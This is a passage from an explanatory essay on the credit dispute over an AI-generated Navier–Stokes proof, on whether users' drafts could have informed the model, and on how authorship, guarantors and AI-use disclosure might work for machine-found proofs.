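| Authorship | Buckmaster alone could write a paper on the Navier–Stokes result. Bubeck twice said that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. | Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. |
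| Status of the pair's work | It was a purely personal collaboration. | The pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so Bubeck couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. |
| Buckmaster's career | When he said that he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" and later "I don't have to be nice." | Bubeck asked why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations. He says he took the remark back at once, and he has apologized for it. |

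The two accounts of authorship may both be accurate, because Buckmaster's complaint concerns a possible paper about Navier–Stokes and Bubeck's denial concerns the pair's own work. Both men say Bubeck was reluctant to have an Anthropic employee on a paper about OpenAI's proof. That worry is understandable for a company with secrets to protect, but it is unrelated to who contributed what.

Nobody disputes that Bubeck raised the subject of Buckmaster's career. Judging whether he meant it as a threat depends partly on his tone, which outsiders can't determine from two written recollections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck had acted with "integrity and generosity", but Altman was not a neutral judge.

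Buckmaster was careful to limit what he alleged. He wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know "what their model did, or how." Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

### Could the drafts have helped OpenAI's model?

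Throughout the project, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. In principle, OpenAI's staff or agents could have looked the drafts up while working on the problem, or the company could have trained its model on them earlier. In the second case, the model might have learned an idea from them without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Buckmaster says he asked about both possibilities on the calls. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

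OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, TNW reported. But the company wrote on 8 September that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Removing identifying details from data may protect someone's privacy, but it doesn't protect their claim to have had a mathematical idea first, because the idea is just as useful without their name on it.

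The next evening OpenAI told *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. This is a much stronger denial, and it covers the mid-August breakthrough, but not Alpöge's prompts or the earlier months of the collaboration.

Whether OpenAI trains on a user's data also depends on the type of account. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explains that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Live Science noted that it was unclear which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use of Codex.

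The main circumstantial evidence is the similarity of the two approaches. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and he didn't think a model would find that approach within days from the problem statement alone. He took the word "forced" as a red flag when he heard it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly.

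Even if they are similar, there is an innocent explanation. Versions C and D explicitly allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Terence Tao wrote on 7 September, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that experts now widely expected a smooth force to be enough. The agents also found a blow-up of the Euler equations with no force, which the pair had not done, so the agents were clearly capable of going beyond the drafts.

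There is therefore little evidence that OpenAI used the pair's work, and some evidence that it didn't need to. But OpenAI holds nearly all the records that could settle the question. Wu (2026), in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise*, concludes that the dispute shows the person whose work was at stake "had no way to check," but doesn't prove theft. According to TNW, it would help to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data, and to see the agents' logs. There doesn't seem to have been an independent inquiry, a settlement, or a change in OpenAI's data policy since then.

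### Who got credit

The two sides largely agree on priority. OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and it claims priority for Navier–Stokes. It does not intend to claim the Clay prize. Its proof may qualify only through what Howlett calls a "controversial loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

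In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026), the European Mathematical Society celebrated the proof as a milestone but stressed that it "does not come out of a vacuum". It pointed out that the strategy is closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites, and mentioned the recent progress by Alpöge and Buckmaster. It left questions of authorship and credit for the community to resolve. Its most specific worry was that OpenAI had used an internal model unavailable to other researchers, which the society called a major problem for open science and equal opportunity.

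The statement describes the mathematics fairly, and naming the people whose program made the proof possible was probably the most useful thing the society could do that week. Martínez-Zoroa told *Quanta* that it would have been nice to finish the work themselves, but that he was happy for Buckmaster. The society didn't discuss the calls or the drafts, so it gave no guidance on how competitors should treat each other.

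Other mathematicians objected to the race itself. Tao warned that "indiscriminate strip-mining of open problems" could destroy the environment in which new techniques and mathematicians develop (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*). He also complained that companies rarely publish their models' failed attempts, which often help people make progress on other problems. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, released a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics also launched that week, although its founders had started organizing before the Navier–Stokes news (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

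### Why a rumor now matters so much

Under the older customs, OpenAI was entitled to try the problem. The Clay prize was open to everyone, a rumor isn't information shared in confidence, and the pair did not have a proof of the full result. OpenAI also offered them more than many human competitors would have. Its conduct after 3 September is harder to defend, because it knew by then that Buckmaster had related work he wanted to present properly. Its stated aim was to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and waiting a few weeks would hardly have defeated that aim. OpenAI didn't wait, and the pair published a paper that embarrassed them. OpenAI could answer that the rumors were already spreading and that Anthropic might have announced first, but both of these reasons concern publicity.

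The customs worked fairly well when a competitor who heard a rumor still needed years of training and months of work to act on it. OpenAI needed neither, and if Bubeck is right that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, a rumor and a large budget were enough.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had recently observed that a rumor of a bug is now enough to find it. People who know that a program has an unpatched flaw can set their AI agents to search for it. In mathematics, a rumor that someone has solved a problem with AI suggests which of many open problems is within reach of current models. A company can use the rumor to decide where to spend its money, even if the rumor is false.

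It is also new for the competitor to supply the tools. A company that makes microscopes doesn't see what its customers put under them, but an AI company can receive every draft, failed attempt and half-formed idea that a researcher types in. Even if it never looks at them, it has a conflict of interest when it works on the same problem. Researchers who suspect it might look will keep their best ideas away from the strongest models, or tell nobody what they are working on. Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI to clear up a rumor, but the next person in his position probably won't be as open.

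The closest written rule is in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which, according to the University of Edinburgh's summary, asks commercial users of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research. Those standards are reasonable but incomplete, because academics never needed a clear rule about what to do with a rumor.

### What rules might help

AI companies could keep customers' data away from the models they use to work on open problems. Besides keeping the research team out of customers' accounts, a company would have to make sure the model didn't learn from customers' drafts in training. It would need to exclude all unpublished research from its training data, or at least the data of anyone who asks. It would then lose expert researchers' drafts, which are some of its most valuable training material. Customers would also still be relying on a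 promise. An outside auditor with access to the training records could make that promise more credible, but audits are expensive and the auditor would see the confidential drafts too. Wu prefers to keep unpublished work on one's own computer, which is safer but means giving up the strongest models, because companies run those only on their own servers.

It would be easier to keep dated logs. When a company starts work on a well-known problem, it could record its first prompts, the model it used and the date, and publish these with the proof. Buckmaster recalls learning that OpenAI's team started on the version without a force, while OpenAI writes that it gave different versions to different groups of agents. The first prompts would show which account is right, and so whether someone later steered the agents toward the forced version. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts,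 so it evidently didn't consider them too secret to share. One objection is that publishing them would reveal something about how the company manages its agents. A more serious one is that a log can't show what a model learned in training, or what the people writing the prompts had heard.

A company that knows someone else is close to the same result could also give them notice before it publishes. Security researchers do something similar when they give a software maker time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. For a mathematical result, three or four weeks would usually be enough to turn a checked proof into a readable paper. The company would risk a leak, or a third group publishing first. Notice can also do harm, because the other side learns that the problem is solvable and may then start a search of their own. Notice with a deadline of a day or two mainly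 puts pressure on them, as happened here. The period should be long enough to be useful, and the company shouldn't attach conditions about who may be an author.

A stricter rule would bar companies from starting work on a problem because they have heard that someone else is close to solving it. Companies can restrain themselves when they want to. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Chen told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. But this rule would be easy to abuse, since anyone could reserve a famous problem by hinting that they had nearly solved it. It would also be hard to enforce, because a company could say that it had already planned to work on the problem.

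Researchers could register their work in progress in sealed records. A public register of who is working on what would be a mistake, because it would give competitors a list of promising targets and let people claim problems they had barely started on. Sealed records avoid both problems. For centuries, scientists have deposited sealed envelopes with the French Academy of Sciences to prove what they knew and when. Researchers can now do the same by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it matches. This costs almost nothing, and it works especially well with a Lean proof, because readers can then check that the sealed file did prove the theorem.

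Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a hash of their proof on 22 August and kept working on their paper. The hash would have been good evidence that they were first, but it couldn't have stopped OpenAI from announcing its own result and getting most of the attention. For a hash to secure credit, journals, prize committees and reporters would have to agree to treat it as grounds for priority, perhaps on condition that the researchers publish the proof within a few months. Otherwise the safest way to protect a result is to release the code immediately and explain it later. The pair decided against that in September, but Alpöge did it with the Riemann proof in November.

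## Deciding who is named as author

Even when nobody disputes who obtained a result first, someone has to decide whose names go on the paper. OpenAI (2026) faced that decision on 20 May, when it announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

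OpenAI signed the paper "OpenAI" and listed no human authors. Four days later Bill Gasarch, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), named three of the people involved. Lijie Chen had used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the few people who handled the last steps. Both men had a point. Readers need to know whom to ask about the proof, but a conventional author line with those three names would have credited them with an argument none of them devised.

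### What the existing rules require

Many journals, especially medical ones, follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
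3. final approval of the version to be published
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

The ICMJE (2026) recommends that everyone who meets its criteria be named as an author. Raising money, supervising the group in a general way or editing the language is not enough. The committee reasons that authorship brings academic, social and financial benefits, so it should go to people who deserve credit and can take responsibility. Chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The committee kept that rule when it updated its recommendations in January 2026 and expanded its guidance on AI.

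The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, gives the same main reason in a position statement from February 2023. COPE (2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted the statement, according to the AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

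The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes some of the main journals in theoretical computer science, has a stricter rule. ACM (2023) requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" who made substantial intellectual contributions to some part of the work and takes full responsibility for all of it. ACM allows pen names if it has the author's real contact details, but it does not allow collective authorship. It wants the contact details so that every named author is accountable, according to the wording quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, from August 2026. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, written for a computing education conference, quotes a further revision under which named authors are responsible for any problematic content, whatever its source.

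COPE's legal reasons are weaker than the argument from responsibility, because a human coauthor could sign the license and declare that the model's developer stands to profit from the paper. But even a strict publisher like ACM sometimes separates having done the work from being able to answer for it. ACM makes an exception for authors who die before publication, who can still be listed with the family's or estate's permission although they can't answer for the work. Conversely, someone who has earned authorship but is banned from publishing with ACM may appear in the acknowledgments instead.

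The rules assume, though, that at least one person both contributed substantially and can be accountable. For an AI-generated proof, the system made the main contribution but can't be accountable, while the people who can be accountable may have contributed very little. None of the three bodies explains what to do with a paper that has no eligible author. Inventing one risks retraction, because COPE's newer guidelines tell journals to retract papers that have fictitious authorship or raise serious concerns about accountability, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

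### Four ways to sign an AI-generated proof

| Name on the result | Who gets the credit | Who answers for it | What it misdescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who prompted the system | That person | That person, who may not understand the proof | Who came up with the argument |
| The company | The company | The company, but no particular employee | Which people did what, and that a model produced the argument |
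| The model | The model, and so the company that sells it | Nobody, unless the paper also names a person | What the system can do after publication, since it can't answer for the work |
| No author, with a named guarantor | Nobody for the argument, and the guarantor for checking it | The guarantor, within stated limits | Any substantial guidance that people gave the system |

**The prompter** chose the problem, ran the system and decided that the output was worth publishing. Naming that person makes most sense when they also did a lot of work in between. Alpöge guided Claude for almost six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis, and leaving his name off would have hidden that work. By contrast, Gowers describes two occasions when his much younger collaborators prompted GPT-5.6 Pro and it solved, in one go, a problem he and they had thought hard about. Their earlier thinking probably made them good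 judges of the answer, but by his account the solution wasn't theirs.

Lazić (2026), in *Where I Stand on AI*, attacks the many recent papers that carry human names under the motto "AI generated, human verified". He compares their authors to a professor who gives a PhD student a problem, receives a full solution, makes cosmetic changes and posts it as sole author, with a note that it was "student generated, professor verified". He expects the objection that a student is human and can complain. The objection has some merit, because the professor harms the student's career, while someone who prompts a model harms nobody's. But the professor and the prompter both mislead readers and hiring committees about their own abilities. The analogy is a good argument against giving the prompter credit for the proof, but it doesn't show that the model should get the credit.

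Polishing the text does little to qualify someone as an author. According to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ghost authors don't qualify because they can make an article readable but can't verify its content. A prompter who tidies up a proof in an unfamiliar field is in the same position.

Some people are comfortable signing work that an AI wrote. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), signed by a general co-chair of a 2027 ACM conference, explains that an AI wrote most of the post in about an hour and that it nonetheless "reflects 100% my opinion." This seems fine for an opinion piece, because a person can adopt an opinion by agreeing with it, but no one becomes the discoverer of a proof that way.

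**The company.** Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, discussed the "OpenAI" signature in his post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He thought the closest comparison was the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about the unit distance result, but he thought that if OpenAI formally published the paper, it should list everyone who worked on the model and name at least a corresponding author to handle legal matters.

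The comparison is useful mainly because OpenAI didn't do what ATLAS did. A group name works when readers can find out who is in the group. ICMJE allows one on that condition, and requires the group to identify the members who take credit and responsibility. ACM would not allow one. Physicists have also had to write down who counts as a member. In 1988 a collaboration at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers would also be authors of the first. A 1994 rule for the DØ detector at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week. Both examples come from the historian Peter Galison, as cited in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*. OpenAI would need a similar rule, which would be awkward to write because a model's training depends on everyone from data engineers to the staff who run the computers. Meanwhile, other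 people have to guess whom to credit. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), which raised the exponent to 1.014, credits "a team at OpenAI".

Fortnow would leave out the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from, because authors cite the people they rely on and don't add them as coauthors. He would also stop listing the company once it releases the model. After that, he regards the model as a tool, though an outsider who solves a problem with it should disclose its role. This is practical, but the model contributes the same thing to the proof before and after its release. The release changes only who picks the problem, runs the system and decides to publish. Doing those things is a good reason to hold someone responsible for the result, but a rather poor one for calling them its discoverer.

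**The model.** Listing the model as an author tells readers where the argument came from. One reader of Silicon Reckoner proposed allowing an AI as a coauthor with no responsibility of its own, since every human author already has to answer for the whole paper. ACM's exception for dead authors shows that this could work. But a dead colleague earned the recognition, and their family may care about it. A model gains nothing from being an author, while its developer gets an advertisement on every paper that lists the model. A sentence elsewhere in the paper could tell readers where the argument came from just as well.

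Another of Fortnow's examples shows why people feel uneasy about leaving the system out. You and a student write a paper by email, each doing half the work. Then you learn that the student has mostly been pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the paper but finds it strange to publish as sole author. It is strange because people read a single name as a claim to all the ideas. You can publish under your name alone without making that claim if you state which half came from ChatGPT, much as ACM would acknowledge a banned colleague.

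Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, but reads papers and occasionally writes one. He suggests that whoever built it is the author, but then asks about someone who just tells an ordinary AI agent to read papers and prove theorems. In that case, it seems best to say that the theorem has no author, because the person who set up the agent didn't know what it would work on, let alone how. They did choose to release the result, so they should take responsibility for that choice or find someone who will. This example is more realistic than it sounds, since a commenter pointed out that an AI had apparently written the prompt for the unit distance problem too.

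### OpenAI against the Declaration

Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans in the mathematical community and "should not be given to automated systems." Its drafters say this is because AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result" but doesn't replace it.

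OpenAI replied on 1 August in its "Ten advances" announcement. It expressed respect for the signers but argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced. It said that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work." The company nonetheless took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

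Gowers had raised a similar objection six days earlier. He wasn't sure what the Declaration's recommendation meant in a case like the unit distance problem. He said people had explained the proof wonderfully and had created the deep mathematics the model used, but the solution had not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view." He doubted that mathematicians need to preserve the ownership of theorems at all, pointing out that astronomers manage even though most stars have no names.

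Michael Harris, one of the Declaration's drafters, defended it on Silicon Reckoner. He reads Gowers as wanting to let AI systems be authors, and reports that Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, refuses to endorse the Declaration on the same grounds. Harris's reading goes a little further than what Gowers wrote, because someone can deny that a proof has any human author without thinking that the model is its author.

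Harris mainly argues that "author" is a social convention with a history, so logic can't settle who qualifies. Communities choose their conventions to suit their values, and he calls that choice political in Aristotle's sense. The changing authorship rules in particle physics are good evidence for his argument. He supports the human-only rule because he values mathematics as a human practice. On Silicon Reckoner, he advises mathematicians who feel strongly about the question to act politically, for instance by lobbying editorial boards.

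He is right that authorship is a convention, but a convention can still mislead people. Physicists know that someone named among three thousand authors didn't necessarily write the analysis. Readers of a single-author mathematics paper still generally assume that the person named found the proof. If mathematicians keep the human-only rule, they will have to tell readers that this assumption no longer holds. Calling authorship a convention doesn't answer OpenAI's complaint, which is about what readers will believe.

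Harris also offers two examples. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks wouldn't be its author, because they had no intention of being one. And after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, courts spent decades on who was responsible, but nobody suggested blaming the tank. Both examples count against treating the model as an author, but they don't support naming a human author either. Nobody would be the author of the proof in the blocks, including whoever noticed it, and the courts could hold a company responsible for the Bhopal leak without first deciding who had "authored" it. Together, the examples fit Gowers's position at least as well as Harris's.

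In a private message quoted by Silicon Reckoner, another drafter gave the sharpest reply to OpenAI, calling it "very clever and extremely political" of its team to take all the responsibility and no credit. Declining personal credit makes the staff look modest and scrupulous while establishing that a machine can be the source of great mathematics. OpenAI sells that machine, so when its staff credit Astra, they are advertising a product, and "no credit" is hardly accurate. A commenter on Fortnow's post made the same accusation more crudely about the unit distance paper, calling the missing names deceptive marketing ahead of a stock-market listing.

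That is a fair description of OpenAI's interests, but it doesn't show that the company's statement is false. If Astra did generate the proofs, then naming an OpenAI employee as their discoverer would be wrong no matter who profits from saying so. Harris can't very well object to a political move as such, either, since he defends his own side's position as political. (He also ran OpenAI's statement through the AI detector Pangram, which attributed the sentence about honest attribution to an AI. He has no opinion on how reliable the detector is, and the sentence would be just as true or false if a person had written it.)

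The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI doesn't ask journals to let a model take responsibility for errors, and the drafters want authors to disclose the tools they used. They disagree about credit for the discovery. The drafters want results to have specific authors who take that credit, and they allow only humans to take it. OpenAI thinks no human can honestly take credit for a proof that Astra generated. OpenAI is right about that, and a paper can state prominently that an AI system found the proof without obliging anyone to give the system a prize.

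### Can anyone be careful without the credit?

One commenter on Silicon Reckoner argued that whoever gets credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its flaws. Getting both gives authors a reason to check their work, and OpenAI's arrangement seems to remove half of that reason.

Other professions separate credit from responsibility. An auditor signs a company's accounts without having written them or earned any of the profit. Auditors are careful because clients pay them to check, and because a careless one can lose a license or a lawsuit. This doesn't always work. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron, and the firm collapsed after the fraud came out. In mathematics, the person who vouches for a result likewise needs something to gain from checking well, though not necessarily credit for the theorem, and something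 to lose from checking badly. They should also be able to refuse to vouch for it.

The evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof did so very thoroughly, though they had no share in the discovery. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and people will remember who helped. In August, many of the AI-generated proofs in the Erdős problems database still had nobody to vouch for them. Goodwill and curiosity are apparently enough to get a few spectacular results checked, but people will need either payment or some recognized credit to check the rest.

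A company's promise to take responsibility has some value. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, and it quickly reworded the "Ten advances" announcement when mathematicians complained. But one error does little harm to a company that releases hundreds of results, while it could do great harm to a person who has put their name to three. Readers also don't know whom to contact when a company says only "We take responsibility." A named employee would have a stronger motive to check the results, provided the company lets that person stop a release even after the press event is scheduled.

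Naming a person as author can also become an empty formality. In *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, López-Corona (2026) warns about the "ceremonial human" who signs a result but can't reconstruct its decisive steps. He considers a project properly governed only if people can trace the result's origin, reconstruct its key reasoning, find errors in it, stop or withdraw it, and publicly answer for the parts they are competent to judge. He proposes an audit to test this but admits that nobody has validated it.

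The demand for reconstruction seems too strict as a condition for vouching that a theorem is true. Nobody could reconstruct the Riemann proof in its first week, yet people could responsibly certify that Lean had checked it. But if a proof hasn't been formalized, a guarantor who can't follow the argument has no basis for a guarantee, so López-Corona's standard is about right.

### Roles, a line for the system and a guarantor

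Several proposals keep the human author but add information. The most established is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a list of 14 roles such as conceptualization, software, validation and writing the original draft. ACM already prefers these labels for people who helped with a paper but don't qualify as authors. The labels would have eased the argument between Gasarch and Bubeck, since a paper can list Sellke and Sawhney under "validation" without suggesting that they found the proof.

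CRediT fits mathematics badly, however, because it has no role for finding a proof. The nearest is "formal analysis", which it defines as applying mathematical and other techniques to a study's data. López-Corona suggests five categories that fit better: conceptual work such as posing the problem, generating candidate arguments, formalizing them, maintaining the software and libraries, and explaining the result. ICMJE encourages journals to publish what each person contributed but warns that a list of roles doesn't settle how much someone must do to be an author.

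López-Corona more usefully proposes recording two things about each participant *i*, as a pair (P_i, E_i). P_i is what the participant contributed, and E_i is the set of claims they are competent and authorized to endorse. The maintainer of a Lean library may have a large P and a small E. A model can have a very large P, but its E is always empty. An expert who checks an AI-generated proof may have had almost no part in producing it and still be able to endorse every line. A conventional author list represents both with a single name, which worked well enough when contribution and endorsement usually went together.

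Caparelli Piochi's poster, *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, proposes a similar arrangement. It grades AI's role from tool, through assistant and collaborator, to autonomous discoverer. A paper at the top grade would need a section describing the AI contributor and a statement in which named people accept responsibility for specific aspects of the work. It seems reasonable to worry, as Caparelli Piochi does, that researchers will hide an AI system's role and claim all the credit if journals forbid AI authorship without offering another way to record what the system did.

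Under Caparelli Piochi's plan, humans would still be the authors of even a Nobel-worthy discovery made by a machine. He compares them to the scientists who built a telescope and won the prize for what it detected. The comparison supports crediting an AI system's developers much more than its users. Someone who rents an hour on a telescope that chooses its own target and writes up the findings has not built anything. The plan is more convincing on opaque reasoning. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its answer, people should be accountable for the tests they designed and ran on it, for disclosing the limits of those tests, and for deciding to publish anyway.

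A separate line for the system can be very short. The Erdős problems website credits one result to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)", which gives Price credit only for prompting. Readers can see what produced the proof and who was using it, but not whether Price or anyone else will take responsibility for it.

A guarantor takes responsibility for a result. Medical editors have discussed the idea since 1997, when Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed replacing authors with contributors and guarantors. If the people concerned agreed, a note under the title of the unit distance result might have read: "An internal OpenAI model generated this proof. Lijie Chen ran the model. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof and take responsibility for its correctness." The note would also have to name another person to take responsibility for the citations. Bubeck could hardly object that such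 a note robs the rest of the company of credit, because it doesn't credit these three people with building the model. OpenAI could credit the builders in a paper about the model itself.

Journals would still want authors, but a person can write a paper without having discovered the proof in it. Someone who works through an AI-generated argument, reorganizes it and explains why it works has written a paper and can honestly meet the usual criteria for authorship. Gowers would give such a person most of the credit, though he compares it to the gratitude people feel toward the writer of a beautiful textbook. Silicon Reckoner points out that OpenAI will have to find human authors if it wants any of the ten results in an ACM journal. It can do so without misleading readers if the title page or abstract makes clear that Astra discovered the proofs. If nobody has done enough work on a manuscript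 to be its author, it probably isn't ready for a journal and belongs in a public repository with a named guarantor.

### Patents and copyright

US law also requires a human inventor or author. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The Patent Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, and a person who uses one is an inventor only if they conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working thing in mind. Another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office considers that prompts alone generally don't give someone enough control over the output to make them its author, although people can own the parts they write or creatively arrange themselves. Nobody can own a theorem in any case, since patents don't cover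 pure mathematics and copyright protects only the wording of a proof. But a wholly AI-written paper may have no copyright for anyone to sign over to a journal. The stakes are much higher in fields such as drug design, where a company whose AI system invented a molecule can't get a valid patent on it without a human inventor. That gives the company a strong incentive to exaggerate what its chemists did, whereas a company selling AI, such as OpenAI, has an incentive to play down what its mathematicians did.

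## Disclosing how the AI was used

Companies have reasons to misstate how much their AI did. Besides the names on a paper, readers therefore need a disclosure of which tools the authors used, for what, and with how much human direction. A good disclosure helps readers judge how reliable a result is, decide whom to credit for it, and repeat the work.

The disclosure "AI was used in preparing this paper" is too vague to be useful. It would be true whether a chatbot corrected the commas or found the whole proof. Readers can't tell from it whether to look for the kinds of mistakes that models make, or whose idea the argument was. They also can't repeat any of the work without knowing which model the authors used and what they asked it to do. A note that Hadari or Koberda came across while refereeing in September was vague in the same way.

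A short statement can be enough when the AI did little. In *Targeting self-reported and neural error sensitivity*, Härpfer, Kausche and colleagues write that they used GPT 4.1 to improve the paper's readability and language and then reviewed the text. The medical review *Natural Products in Hashimoto’s Thyroiditis* needed a longer statement. It gives the model and the month, and lists what the AI did, including refining the search terms for the literature search and sorting the studies found. It adds that people ran the searches, decided which studies to include, and kept the prompts. These details let a skeptical reader ask whether the search terms missed anything.

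### Four disclosure schemes

Several groups have tried to replace improvised statements with a standard scheme. The most useful one for theorems is in *From Formulation to Articulation*, by the information theorists Tian and Narayanan (2026). They divide research into formulation, solution, verification and exposition, and grade each stage separately. Verification gets two grades because proofs in their field often combine reasoning with long calculations.

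| Stage | What the author states | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation (F) | Who came up with the question | 0: a person; 1: AI substantially reshaped it; 2: AI |
| Solution (S) | How people and AI worked together | 0: a few prompts; 1: a long exchange; 2: an automated system of tools or agents |
| Verification of reasoning (A) | Who checked the whole argument | 0: nobody; 1: the authors or collaborators; 2: an independent expert; 3: a proof checker |
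| Verification of calculations (N) | How solid the numerical parts are | 0: the proof needs none; 1: ordinary numerical evidence; 2: a rigorous certificate; 3: a certificate that someone else reproduced or a proof checker verified |
| Exposition (T) | Who wrote the explanation | 0: mainly AI; 1: AI, with the authors revising; 2: mainly people |

The two verification grades prevent the common mistake of treating a computer check as a proof of the whole theorem. A computer may rigorously confirm a thousand inequalities, but that proves the theorem only if the argument reducing the theorem to those inequalities is also correct. Reporting only the computer check leaves out that argument, which is more likely to be wrong.

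One paper may need several sets of grades. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved a conjecture about the most informative single bit one can compute from noisy data, and then studied the case of several bits. AI systems produced the single-bit proof under the authors' general direction, but the authors chose the constructions and questions for the extension. Tian and Narayanan advise against summarizing such cases as a percentage, because the number would depend on whether one measured time, text or originality.

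Tian and Narayanan tried the scheme on 24 AI-assisted or AI-generated results. People had formulated all 24 questions. In 11 cases the public description didn't give enough detail to show how the people and the AI had worked together, and in nine it didn't give enough to show who, if anyone, had checked the reasoning. Some authors had accepted responsibility for a paper without writing that they had checked it, and Tian and Narayanan rightly don't count that as a check. Vincent Tan avoided the problem in two papers by stating that he had independently verified every statement and proof in the final version.

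*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes a way to disclose AI use in writing. An author can grade a whole document or a single paragraph on three scales: how much AI changed the form of existing text (0 to 4), how the text was generated (from 0 for a human writer to 5 for an automated pipeline), and how thoroughly anyone reviewed it (0 to 4). Three optional scales cover why the author used AI, who controlled the process, and what records exist. According to the paper's own grades, AI restructured its text (F4), generated it through a long conversation (G4) and helped with the concepts (I4), while Xexéo guided the exchange (C2), reviewed everything (E3) and kept partial records (T2).

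That is a lot of information for one line, but Xexéo concedes that the grades will look more precise than they are if authors can't reliably tell neighboring levels apart. The scheme also fits proofs poorly, because who thought of a lemma matters much more than who worded it, and the top level for intent covers everything from suggesting research questions to developing the argument.

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), classifies the tasks that researchers hand over to AI. It is the quickest to use. On a web form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, authors enter who delegated the work and to which model and version, then tick tasks under eight headings, such as methodology, data management and writing. The website turns the answers into a paragraph for the paper. Because everyone picks from the same list, editors can search and compare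 the declarations.

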